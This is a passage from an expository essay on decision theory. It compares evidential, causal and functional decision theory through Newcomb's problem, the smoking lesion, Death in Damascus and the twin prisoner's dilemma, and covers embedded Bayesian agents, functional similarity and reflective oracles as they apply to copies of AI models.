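Suppose the copy has already run, and its output is in a sealed file. As in the dominance argument, defecting earns the agent one more point whatever the output is. A friend who had read the file would therefore want the agent to defect, and the agent can work that out without opening the file.

On this view, EDT confuses producing a good result with producing evidence of one. Lewis called the evidential approach "an irrational policy of managing the news". The standard example, the smoking lesion, goes back to Brian Skyrms. It is set in an imaginary world where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking does not cause cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, people with the lesion love to smoke, and 99% of them get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer $1,000,000.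 If those with the lesion smoke and the others don't, an EDT agent expects $11,000 from smoking and $990,000 from abstaining, so it abstains.

These figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but almost nobody thinks abstaining is sensible here. The agent either has the lesion or lacks it, and giving up cigarettes would sacrifice a pleasure just to get good news about its arteries. A causal decision theorist concludes that an agent makes the same mistake when it gives up money by one-boxing or points by cooperating with its copy.

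### Does self-knowledge remove the correlation?

Defenders of EDT have a good answer to the lesion. The philosopher Ellery Eells asked how the lesion leads anyone to smoke. Presumably it works through a desire, and the agent can notice whether it has that desire. Once it has felt the urge, or "tickle", it has learned all that its choice could have revealed:

P(cancer | urge, smoke) = P(cancer | urge, abstain).

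Once the agent knows about the urge, its choice gives no further evidence about cancer, so the urge *screens off* the choice from the cancer. An EDT agent then smokes, like a CDT agent, because smoking is pleasant. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, think the example is unfair to EDT for another reason. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and cancer. They suggest that philosophers stop using the example.

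The same defence can remove the reason to cooperate. In the friendly-or-hostile example from the first section, an instance that did not know its own type had a conditional payoff of 0.64 for cooperating and 0.36 for defecting. If it examines itself and finds that it is friendly, its co-player cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever it does, so it expects 0.8 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. If it finds that it is hostile, the figures are −0.8 and 0.2. An EDT agent that knows its type therefore defects either way. More generally, if two agents are correlated only through a shared character that each can observe in itself, the correlation gives them no evidential reason to cooperate.

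An exact copy is a harder case, because an agent can know everything that causes its decision and still not know the decision. Until it knows the decision, its cooperating is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates. Eells wanted his defence to cover even this case. He argued that in Newcomb's problem the agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, and that a rational agent knows its own beliefs and desires, so an EDT agent takes both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records Paul Horwich's objection that an agent can know its beliefs and desires without knowing the mechanism that turns them into a choice. The objection is especially strong in the case of copies, because they share this mechanism.

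Eells answered with a version of the defence in which the agent deliberates in stages, taking into account at each stage which way it is leaning. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), rebuilt the idea with formal models of deliberation and found processes for which it works. Whether it works between copies depends on what happens after the last stage the agent can observe. If each copy then adds independent noise, the agent's action provides no evidence about the co-player beyond what its final leaning already provided, and an EDT agent defects. If the copies share every remaining step, the action does provide further evidence, and the EDT agent cooperates. According to the encyclopedia, EDT and CDT can still disagree when a predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. An exact copy resembles such a predictor because it goes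 through every step of the agent's computation, including those the agent cannot introspect. Two language models that sample their words independently are closer to the case in which the defence succeeds.

The tickle defence gets EDT to recommend smoking in the smoking lesion problem by making it agree with CDT, and where it succeeds, an EDT agent loses its reason to cooperate with a copy of itself. Anyone who wants EDT to recommend both smoking and cooperating has to assume that the agent can introspect well enough to detect an urge, but not well enough to foresee its own decision. This seems true of most agents, including people.

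### Why aren't causal decision theorists rich?

Over many rounds with the 99% predictor, agents that take one box average $990,000 and agents that take both average $11,000. CDT agents that meet their copies also earn less than cooperators that meet theirs. One-boxers question whether a theory is rational if its followers can see in advance that they will do worse.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, so they made the best of it by taking the thousand. He argued that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", because the million went only to people who were disposed to choose badly.

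Lewis did not think this settled the matter. He wanted to show that a good enough predictor can enrich people for violating whichever theory is correct, but this is false of EDT. If the predictor announces that it will put a million in the box for anyone it expects to make the choice EDT condemns, that choice becomes strong evidence that the box contains the million, so EDT no longer condemns it. An evidentialist can unexpectedly end up poorer for choosing rationally but, unlike a causalist, cannot expect this when choosing. Lewis called the dispute a standoff. Adam Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) likewise concludes that the argument from wealth does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

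Yudkowsky and Soares try to settle the dispute by asking what the predictor rewards. A predictor could pay only those agents that always pick the alphabetically first option, but nobody would take their wealth as evidence that choosing alphabetically is rational. They consider that game unfair because the payment depends on how the agent decides. In Newcomb's problem, the payment depends only on which boxes the agent takes and is predicted to take, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one. A causalist can answer that this makes the game fair to agents choosing their dispositions before the prediction, but changes nothing for an agent already facing the boxes.

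Another objection is to Lewis's claim that, had he taken one box, he would have been a thousand dollars poorer. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that an agent that is still deliberating has good reason to assert "if I were to take both, I would get only a thousand", because it is nearly sure that this is what it will get if it takes both boxes. It would be bizarre for it to assert that it would get $1,001,000. Lewis would classify such sentences as backtracking, because they change the past to fit the supposed action, and he gave them no weight in decisions. Whether a deliberating agent may reason with them is more or less the original question of whether it should count the correlation.

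Before the predictor has examined it, a CDT agent would pay to bind itself to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. Causalists can accept this without giving up their theory. Some therefore hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to act on it when the time comes. A software developer likewise chooses its agent's disposition in advance. If the developer expects copies of the agent to meet, and gains from what each copy earns, it has an ordinary causal reason to build an agent that cooperates with its copies.

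### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem forgo money but still leave with at least a thousand dollars. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) pays money when it could have left without losing any.

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer cannot randomize in a way the seller is unable to predict.

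The box the buyer picks holds money only if the seller predicted the choice wrongly. Its expected contents are 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so a buyer who pays $1 loses $0.25 on average, and an EDT agent buys nothing.

A CDT agent does not condition on its own purchase. It starts from its beliefs about yesterday. Write p₁ and p₂ for its probabilities that the seller expected it to buy B1 and B2, and p₀ for the probability that she expected it to buy neither. B1 holds money unless she expected the buyer to take B1, and likewise for B2, so

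P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂ and P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁.

Since the three probabilities sum to 1, these two add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. At least one box must therefore hold money with probability 1/2 or more. The agent expects to net at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, so it buys it. Once it has paid, it takes its own choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is worth 75 cents.

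Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a guaranteed one. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. The CDT agent predicts its Tuesday purchase as an outsider would and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so it pays the $0.20. It could have avoided any loss by refusing both offers. A set of deals that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts them is called a Dutch book, and economists and philosophers have long used Dutch books to argue for expected utility theory.

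A seller who predicts which box the agent will buy slightly better than the 50% accuracy of random guessing can profit by adjusting the prize. This matters because a causalist might deny that anybody can predict a CDT agent much better than that. With 55% accuracy, any prize between $2 and about $2.22 works. People are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the agent is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, prediction can be perfect.

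A buyer who chose a box by tossing a coin would make money on the original offer. But standard CDT never gives an agent a positive reason to toss one, since the agent expects the coin to do no better than the box that already looks best. The seller can also announce that she will empty both boxes if she sees the buyer randomising. Tossing a coin would then cause a loss, so the CDT agent picks a box deliberately and loses money as before.

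Another reply is that a decision theory needn't give consistent advice over time. A CDT agent commits to taking one box before the predictor examines it, then takes both afterwards. A causalist can explain this change, because the agent loses its influence over the contents at the examination. EDT is similarly inconsistent when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. But the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the prediction came before both days. It reverses itself only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

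The causalist can also amend the theory. One amendment has the agent carry out on Tuesday whatever plan it would have committed to on Monday. This prevents the sure loss, because a plan to buy nothing beats paying 20 cents, but it doesn't help in the single-day version. A more promising amendment replaces the single probability distribution with several, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is. The buyer judges each option by the distribution under which that option does worst, and so declines both boxes.

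The argument does not show that an agent should count the correlation with its copy, because a CDT agent with this last amendment still takes both of Newcomb's boxes and still defects against its copy, where the worst case is −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their scenario "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", and that seems right about the orthodox theory, at least for agents whose code others can read.

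### Decisions that undermine themselves

The buyer in this story regrets its purchase as soon as it makes it, and causal decision theorists knew of such cases long before. In *Death in Damascus*, an example Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there. Death works from an appointment book, which lists a city for each person based on highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in. Once he becomes confident that he will be in one city, the book probably lists that city and the other looks safer, so a CDT agent in his place can deliberate forever.

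Choices that survive this test are *ratifiable*, meaning they still look best by their causal effects once the agent is sure it will make them. Richard Jeffrey, an evidentialist, brought ratifiability into decision theory so that EDT would give the same advice as CDT in cases like Newcomb's. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes it as an equilibrium concept for a single decision-maker. In the running game against a copy, cooperation is not ratifiable, because an agent sure of cooperating is also sure that its copy cooperates, and defecting would then bring 2 instead of 1. Defection is ratifiable, because an agent sure of mutual defection gets 0 and would get −1 by switching. An EDT agent that must choose a ratifiable option therefore defects against its copy. The philosopher James Joyce has objected that this requirement makes sense only to someone who already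 thinks in terms of causes.

The man in Damascus has no ratifiable choice of city. The two identical delivery agents from the previous section have no ratifiable choice of road either, since whichever road one of them settles on, it expects to meet the other there. Choosing by coin toss is ratifiable for the man if Death cannot foresee the result, because neither city then looks safer. It is also ratifiable for the delivery agents if each tosses its own coin.

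In the box sale, no option is ratifiable unless the agent tosses a coin. An agent sure of buying B1 would prefer B2, and an agent sure of buying nothing would expect both boxes to be full and so prefer to buy one. If the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects the buyer to toss a coin, tossing isn't ratifiable either, because the agent would rather keep its dollar. Causalists have not settled what an agent should do when no option is ratifiable, or when several are. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extended Huttegger's models to such unstable cases and came to doubt that self-knowledge makes EDT and CDT agree in them.

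J. Dmitri Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* proposes a way to repair causal decision theory. Choosing an action can give an agent news about things outside its control and about how much good the action itself will do. Gallow thinks EDT is wrong to count both kinds of news, and that only the second should matter. Learning that the box one is buying is probably empty is bad news of the second kind, while learning that one's copy is probably cooperating is good news of the first kind. An agent that counted only the second kind could refuse to buy the boxes and still defect against its copy.

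### Setting the output of a procedure

FDT is meant to count the correlations with copies and predictors but not the one with the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator influences the other, but it would make little sense to imagine one showing a different sum while the other still showed 7336. They say two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. The lesion doesn't compute the function that determines the agent's choice, so an FDT agent treats its risk of cancer as fixed and smokes. A copy does compute that function, so the agent treats the copy's action as varying with its own.

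This changes what dominance means. The causalist compares two actions while holding the contents of the sealed file fixed. To an FDT agent, that is like holding one calculator's display fixed while changing the other's, because a file written by an exact copy of the agent must match what the agent is about to do.

FDT and EDT also differ in cases where self-knowledge doesn't help. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can predict the agent and never lies. The agent's house may have termites, which would cost $1,000,000. The blackmailer finds out whether it does, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 in exactly two cases: the house is sound and the agent will pay on getting the letter, or the house has termites and the agent will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays, however well it knows itself. If the probability of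 termites is t, an agent that always refuses loses $1,000,000 × t on average. An agent that always pays loses that and, whenever its house is sound, another $1,000. Paying doesn't prevent termites, so CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

In Damascus, an FDT agent reasons that the book will list whichever city its procedure selects. It expects to die in either city, so it may as well stay and avoid the trip. Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares develop the theory further in *Cheating Death in Damascus* and use unstable cases like this one to argue that both older theories have fatal flaws.

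FDT counts the correlation even when the agent can already see what the predictor did. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first on seeing both boxes full. A CDT or EDT agent that sees both boxes full takes both, but an FDT agent leaves the $1,000. It reasons that if its procedure returned "take both" at the sight of a full second box, that box would most likely be empty. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, agents that leave the $1,000 average about $990,000 and agents that take both average about $11,000.

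William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which this kind of reasoning looks absurd. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long gone, put the bomb in Left because it predicted that the agent would take Right, and would have left Left empty had it predicted otherwise. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent should take Left even though it can see the bomb, because agents that take Left nearly always find no bomb and save $100. Defenders answer that the agent's policy makes this situation almost impossible, and that judging the policy by it is like judging a bet only by the one case in which it loses. Critics think an agent that knows it is in that case should act accordingly. The philosopher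 Wolfgang Schwarz thinks FDT conflates choosing rationally with having a disposition that others reward, and calls several of its recommendations insane.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the two sides as being at an impasse and suggests treating FDT as a theory about commitment. This removes much of the conflict with CDT, because a CDT agent that could bind itself before the prediction would often bind itself to do what FDT recommends. The remaining dispute is whether an agent that never made the commitment should act as though it had.

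Another objection is to the formula itself. The output of F(x) for a deterministic agent is a mathematical fact. If F(x) returns "cooperate", then supposing that it returns "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. Ordinary counterfactuals describe a way the world could have been, but the world could not have been one in which F(x) returns "defect". The agent still has to decide what else would be different if it did. An exact copy of F would also return "defect". It is less clear whether the output would change for a program that computes F by another method, a model fine-tuned from the same weights, or a model with a slightly different prompt.

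CDT has a worked-out way to determine what depends causally on an action, since there are methods for inferring causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT has no equivalent for logical structure. Their formula takes a graph of logical dependencies as given, and they call finding a way to construct one perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They also considered having the agent suppose that it used a different decision function. That supposition is coherent, but the agent must then imagine how its predictors would respond to the new function, which again requires knowing what varies with what.

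Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given action. That is an ordinary contingent claim, and a copy would be the same kind of agent. But people with the lesion are also a kind of agent, so this approach may lead the agent to count the correlation between its action and the lesion as well.

MacAskill adds that the line between modelling an agent and merely being correlated with it is hard to draw in the cases where it matters. A predictor might rely on a statistical clue, such as a trait common among one-boxers, without modelling anyone's reasoning. FDT would then treat the prediction like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem and have the agent take both boxes, even if the predictor were extremely accurate. If the method shifted gradually from clues towards simulation, FDT's recommendation would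 at some point flip to one-boxing. Two instances of one model given the same input are clearly on the simulation side, but it is unclear which side two models from different developers are on if they learned from much the same text.

### How philosophers divide

The latest PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 professional philosophers completed in late 2020, included Newcomb's problem. Of the roughly 1,070 who answered the question and knew the problem well enough to judge, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one. Most of the rest gave some other answer or were undecided. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one.

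The majority view among specialists is evidence for CDT, since they know the objections best. But philosophers who already find causal reasoning compelling may also be more likely to take up the subject. The survey did not ask about copies. If Lewis was right that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem, most decision theorists are committed to defecting in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and a substantial minority are committed to cooperating.

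## How can an agent work out what its own choice reveals about others?

An agent that follows EDT in the running game needs to estimate q_C and q_D, the probabilities that the co-player cooperates given that the agent cooperates or defects. When the co-player runs the same model, this estimate has to start from the agent's uncertainty about its own policy because, as the first section noted, independent samples from one policy are evidence about each other only while the agent is unsure what that policy is. Sharing a model therefore does not by itself mean that q_C is close to 1 and q_D is close to 0.

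### One unknown rate behind two choices

Suppose both players cooperate with the same probability θ and draw their random numbers separately. The agent does not know θ, and its beliefs about θ have mean m and variance V. The two draws are independent once θ is fixed, so the probability that both players cooperate is the average of θ², which equals m² + V. Dividing this by m, the probability that the agent cooperates, gives q_C. The same reasoning gives q_D:

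q_C = m + V/m

q_D = m − V/(1 − m)

**q_C − q_D = V / (m(1 − m))**

With mean m, the variance V cannot exceed m(1 − m), and it reaches that limit only if θ is certain to be either 0 or 1. The difference therefore measures the agent's uncertainty about its policy as a fraction of the maximum possible for that mean. In the friendly-or-hostile example, m is 0.5 and V is 0.16, so the difference is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, which matches 0.82 − 0.18.

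Statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown rate with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where larger values of a and b stand for more evidence of cooperation and defection. Its mean is a/(a + b) and its variance is ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)), so the formula reduces to

**q_C − q_D = 1/(a + b + 1).**

| Beliefs about θ | q_C | q_D | Difference | Payoff given cooperation | Payoff given defection |
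|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Beta(1/4, 1/4) | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Beta(1/4, 1/4), after one observed cooperation | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Beta(1, 1) is uniform, so every rate of cooperation is equally likely, and an EDT agent with these beliefs defects. Beta(1/4, 1/4) puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. An EDT agent with these beliefs expects its model to almost always make the same choice but doesn't know which, so its own choice is strong evidence of what the model usually does, and the agent cooperates.

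In the last row, the agent has seen one earlier decision by the same policy in the same situation. Each observation adds 1 to a or b, so the difference drops from 0.67 to 0.40 whether the earlier decision was to cooperate or to defect. If the policy cooperated, the agent raises its probability that its co-player will cooperate from 0.5 to 0.83. But the same observation means it learns less from its own choice, so it defects. With a beta distribution, the agent cooperates only if a + b is less than 1, so a single observation always rules out cooperation. Under other beliefs, cooperating can still be the better choice after an observation, although in the friendly-or-hostile example one observed cooperation also lowers the difference, from 0.64 to 0.39.

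A developer who has logged 1,000 runs of the model on this game would estimate the difference at about 0.001. In this numerical example of the tickle defence, the same choice can therefore be strong evidence to an agent that has never seen itself play, but almost none to the people who tested it.

All of this assumes that the instances make their random draws separately. If two instances start from the same random seed (the number that determines all their later "random" draws), they choose alike even when everybody knows θ.

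### Actions the agent is sure it will not take

A deterministic policy has θ equal to 0 or 1. As long as the agent doesn't know which, the difference is 1, the largest possible value. But if the agent works out that it will cooperate, it gives defection probability zero. This makes q_D zero divided by zero, so the agent no longer has the value it needs to see that cooperating was the better choice.

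One way out is to leave defection a tiny probability and see where q_D goes as that probability shrinks. The trouble is that it can go anywhere:

- If defection would come from a slip in the computation that both instances share, the co-player slips too. Then q_D is 0, and cooperating wins by 1 to 0.
- If each instance can slip only on its own, the co-player almost certainly cooperates anyway. Then q_D approaches 1, and defecting wins by 2 to 1.
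- If the agent starts from Beta(a, a) with a tiny a and has seen one cooperation, q_D approaches 1/2, and the two actions approach a tie at 1 each.

In all three cases the agent is almost certain that both players will cooperate. The cases differ only in what a rare action by the agent would indicate, and that difference is enough to change which choice looks better.

Meulemans and colleagues handle this with two devices. The first is a *grain of uncertainty*, which requires the agent's beliefs to give every action some positive probability after every history. Including one hypothesis under which everything happens at random is enough. The second, for beliefs that become certain in the limit, is a *conditional completion*, which fills in the missing probabilities from a sequence of less certain beliefs, as in the list above. For the twin prisoner's dilemma, they choose a sequence in which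 both copies slip together, which makes cooperation the best choice. These devices make q_D well defined but not necessarily correct, and an agent that always cooperates never collects the data that would show q_D to be wrong.

### Inferring likeness from past moves

Often an agent does not know whether its co-player is a copy. Past behaviour can help. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.1 to the co-player's being a copy that always makes the same move, and otherwise expects a stranger who agrees with it by accident half the time. After n matching moves, Bayes' rule gives

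P(copy | n matches) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ).

The odds that the co-player is a copy start at 1 to 9 and double with each match. They reach 8 to 9 after three matches, a probability of about 0.47, and 16 to 9 after four, a probability of 0.64. A copy's move depends entirely on the agent's move, while a stranger's move doesn't depend on it at all, so q_C − q_D equals the probability that the co-player is a copy. An EDT agent in the running game would therefore defect after three matches and cooperate after four.

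A single mismatch rules out an exact copy. If the agent allows for imperfect copies that match 90% of the time, a match multiplies the odds by 1.8 and a mismatch multiplies them by 0.2, so one mismatch cancels nearly three matches. The agent also needs a fifth match before cooperating, because even a confirmed imperfect copy gives a difference of only 0.8.

The weak point is the assumed 1/2 probability of accidental agreement. If strangers defect 95% of the time, a shared defection multiplies the odds by only 1/0.95, and the agent needs 43 of them instead of four matches. A single shared cooperation multiplies the odds by 20, raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.69. Unusual matches provide most of the information, for the same reason that shared mistakes on an exam reveal more than shared correct answers.

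Separate minds that reach the same answers can mislead the agent more seriously. Two competent programs with no common origin will both take a free point when offered one. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.1 to facing a copy of itself, 0.7 to a stranger who matches its moves half the time, and 0.2 to a like-minded stranger, who has made the same move in every easy game so far but will decide the present, harder one independently. The copy and the like-minded stranger would both produce every match seen so far, so more matches can't distinguish them. The probability of a copy rises towards 0.1/0.3, or one third, which never gives the agent enough reason to cooperate. An agent that left the like-minded stranger out of its hypotheses would become almost certain that it faced a copy.

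Convergent reasoning can still be informative. An agent's choice is evidence about the other program's choice if the two will also reason alike about the present game and the agent doesn't yet know where that reasoning leads.

Imitation can also produce matching moves. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move, so it will have matched every move of an agent that has always cooperated. But tit-for-tat's current move depends on the agent's previous move, not its current one. The agent can distinguish tit-for-tat from a copy of itself by changing its move, because a copy changes in the same round while tit-for-tat changes one round later.

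Meulemans and colleagues analyse two agents that are identical but do not know it. The agents play the running game repeatedly, with 1 added to every payoff, and care only about the current round. Each gives probability α to the co-player's having exactly its own policy, and otherwise takes the co-player's policy to be a separate draw from the same pool of deterministic policies. Write M for the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would have made the moves seen so far. Each agent cooperates when

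α > M/(1 + M),

which is the point at which the probability of facing a copy passes 1/2. At the start M is 1, so agents with α = 0.1 both defect. They notice that they matched, and M falls. If it halves with each round, they defect four times and then cooperate for good.

Identical agents may also never start cooperating. If policies that always defect make up a fifth of the pool, M cannot fall below 0.2 while both agents defect, and agents with α = 0.1 need it to fall below 1/9. Both then keep defecting, and each reasonably but wrongly explains the matching moves as those of two separate defectors. Whether a pair of identical agents ends up cooperating or defecting forever can therefore depend on what they believed about strangers before the first move.

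### An agent that predicts itself

The Beta calculation treats the agent's choice as a random draw at rate θ, but the agent actually chooses by comparing two payoffs. If it starts from the uniform distribution, the comparison favors defecting, and every copy that makes the same comparison defects too. The true rate is therefore exactly 0, a value to which the uniform distribution gives probability zero. The agent's hypotheses covered many ways its model might behave, but not that it would choose by carrying out this calculation.

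Meulemans and colleagues built a theory for agents that include themselves in what they predict. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment, each of which gives the probability of what the agent will perceive after each action. The agent treats its actions as inputs and does not predict them, so it learns nothing from having chosen them. An *embedded Bayesian agent* instead has hypotheses about whole universes, which include the agent itself.

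1. **Hypotheses.** Each hypothesis λ, called a universe, gives probabilities for the entire sequence of the agent's actions and percepts. A percept is whatever reaches the agent after an action, including its reward. The universe thus describes the agent's policy together with everything else, other agents included.
2. **Joint prediction.** The agent gives each universe a weight w(λ) and averages their predictions. The average contains a *self-model*, which predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept given that action.
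3. **Planning.** The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward according to the environment model. When it considers an action a after a history h, it first updates its weights as though it had seen itself take a:

   w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / Σ_κ w(κ | h) κ(a | h)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the universes κ that the agent considers. The agent then predicts the percept e with these new weights, as Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a).
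4. **Action and learning.** The agent acts, perceives the result, and updates its weights on both the action and the result.

The friendly-or-hostile example shows what the third step changes. Both instances are friendly in one universe and hostile in the other, and their moves are independent within each universe. An ordinary agent that splits each universe into "me" and "the rest" and keeps only the rest predicts that its co-player will cooperate with probability 0.5, whichever move the agent itself makes. The embedded agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that it is in the friendly universe, so when it cooperates, it predicts 0.82. In the theory's model of repeated games, simultaneous moves are also always independent within each universe, so all correlation between them comes from uncertainty about the universe, just as it comes from uncertainty about θ in the Beta model.

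Planning over an unlimited future is very demanding, so Meulemans and colleagues also describe agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and assume they will then behave as their self-model predicts. Because the self-model has learned from earlier choices made this way, its predictions also account for the agent's future improvement. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent can fail to reach the best policy no matter how long it learns.

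Unlike an FDT agent, an embedded agent never has to suppose that a fixed program returns something other than its actual output. This is because it does not know which program it is running, and some of its hypotheses predict each action it considers. However, like EDT, it takes into account any correlation its hypotheses contain, including one like the smoking lesion's. It also faces the problem of zero probability again once it becomes certain of its own deterministic policy.

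The agent's beliefs can also trap it. If it believes that any departure from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a universe with terrible rewards, it never departs from that behaviour, and nothing corrects the belief. Meulemans and colleagues show that such beliefs can make any deterministic policy look optimal. Ordinary Bayesian agents can fall into similar traps, but only if they believe that the departure would cause the harm.

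### Measuring likeness in bits

An embedded agent's weights can link its own policy π to its environment ν, which contains the other agents. Meulemans and colleagues call this link *functional similarity* and define its degree in a universe λ, made up of π and ν, as

S(λ) = log₂ [ w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ].

The numerator is the weight of finding the policy and environment together, and the denominator is what that weight would be if they were unrelated. Averaged over all universes, S is the *mutual information* between policy and environment, the number of bits that learning one reveals about the other. This average is zero only if the agent treats the two as independent, in which case an embedded agent acts exactly like an ordinary one.

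In the friendly-or-hostile example, each universe, each type of policy and each type of co-player has weight 1/2, so S is log₂(0.5/0.25), or one bit. If the two instances had been trained separately and each was friendly or hostile at random, S would be zero.

An agent that believes its own policy and its environment are linked can use what it plans to do as a clue to what others will do, which can improve its predictions in situations it has never faced. Averaged over its own prior, it predicts at least as well as an agent that has the same beliefs about policy and about environment but treats the two as unrelated.

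However, the agent can't decide whether to cooperate from the number of bits alone. Suppose that friendly models cooperate 55% of the time and hostile ones 45%. The two instances still share a full bit, since learning one's type reveals the other's, but q_C − q_D is only 0.01, because a single move is very weak evidence of type. S also ignores the direction of the correlation. If the agent were sure that its co-player had the opposite type, S would again be one bit, but cooperating would be evidence that the co-player defects. Functional similarity is therefore only a first step, and in the running game the agent must also turn its beliefs about policies into probabilities of actions.

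### Why it is hard to include the truth

If a Bayesian agent's prior gives positive probability to the universe it is really in, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. This condition is called the *grain of truth*. It does not require the world to stay the same, so it covers other players who are also learning. In the early 1990s, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used it to show that ordinary Bayesian players who repeatedly play the same game together come to play something close to a Nash equilibrium.

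The condition is hard to meet when the world contains other agents of the same kind. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, first give a small example where it is met. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma consider only policies that cooperate until a set round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. Whatever weights a player gives these policies, its best reply is also one of them, so each player has the other's true policy among its hypotheses. This fails if tit-for-tat is added to the set, because the best reply to the larger set isn't in it.

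Adding the missing policy may not be enough. If we add player 1's best reply to the list of policies that player 2 considers, player 2's beliefs change, and its best reply may become one that player 1 has not considered. Adding that reply to player 1's list may change player 1's best reply in turn, and so on. A solution has to be a fixed point, a set of hypotheses that already contains the best replies of agents who hold it.

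An agent that considers every computable hypothesis still cannot count on learning to predict another agent like itself. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers all computable environments, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans optimally. But no program can compute what AIXI does, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not among those the first one considers.

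### Two oracles

Both known solutions for such large sets of hypotheses use an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can always answer. A program with access to the oracle doesn't need to simulate a co-player that is simulating it.

A *reflective oracle*, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, takes a program, an input and a number p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. The program may query the same oracle, even about itself, which could lead to a paradox. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program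 always outputs 1, so the answer is also wrong.

The oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers this question with a fair coin toss, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither answer is false. If each of the identical delivery agents from earlier sections asks whether its copy is likely to take road A, the only consistent answer is likewise a separate coin toss for each.

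With such an oracle, an agent can find out how likely a co-player is to cooperate by asking whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time. Leike and colleagues proved that the set of policies a program can carry out with access to a reflective oracle contains every computable policy and also the best replies of Bayesian agents whose hypotheses cover the whole set.

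Even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent that must also learn the rules of its environment may play badly, because it may forever avoid an action that seems risky and never discover that it is safe. Leike and colleagues address this with *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true for a while. These agents come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a version of this result for any computable game, known or unknown.

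Agents can reach a bad equilibrium. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that two Thompson samplers need not end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since constant defection is also an equilibrium. These are also ordinary agents, which predict each other well but don't treat their own actions as evidence about each other. Meulemans and colleagues extended the construction to embedded agents and showed that they settle into a different kind of equilibrium, which takes the correlation between their actions into account.

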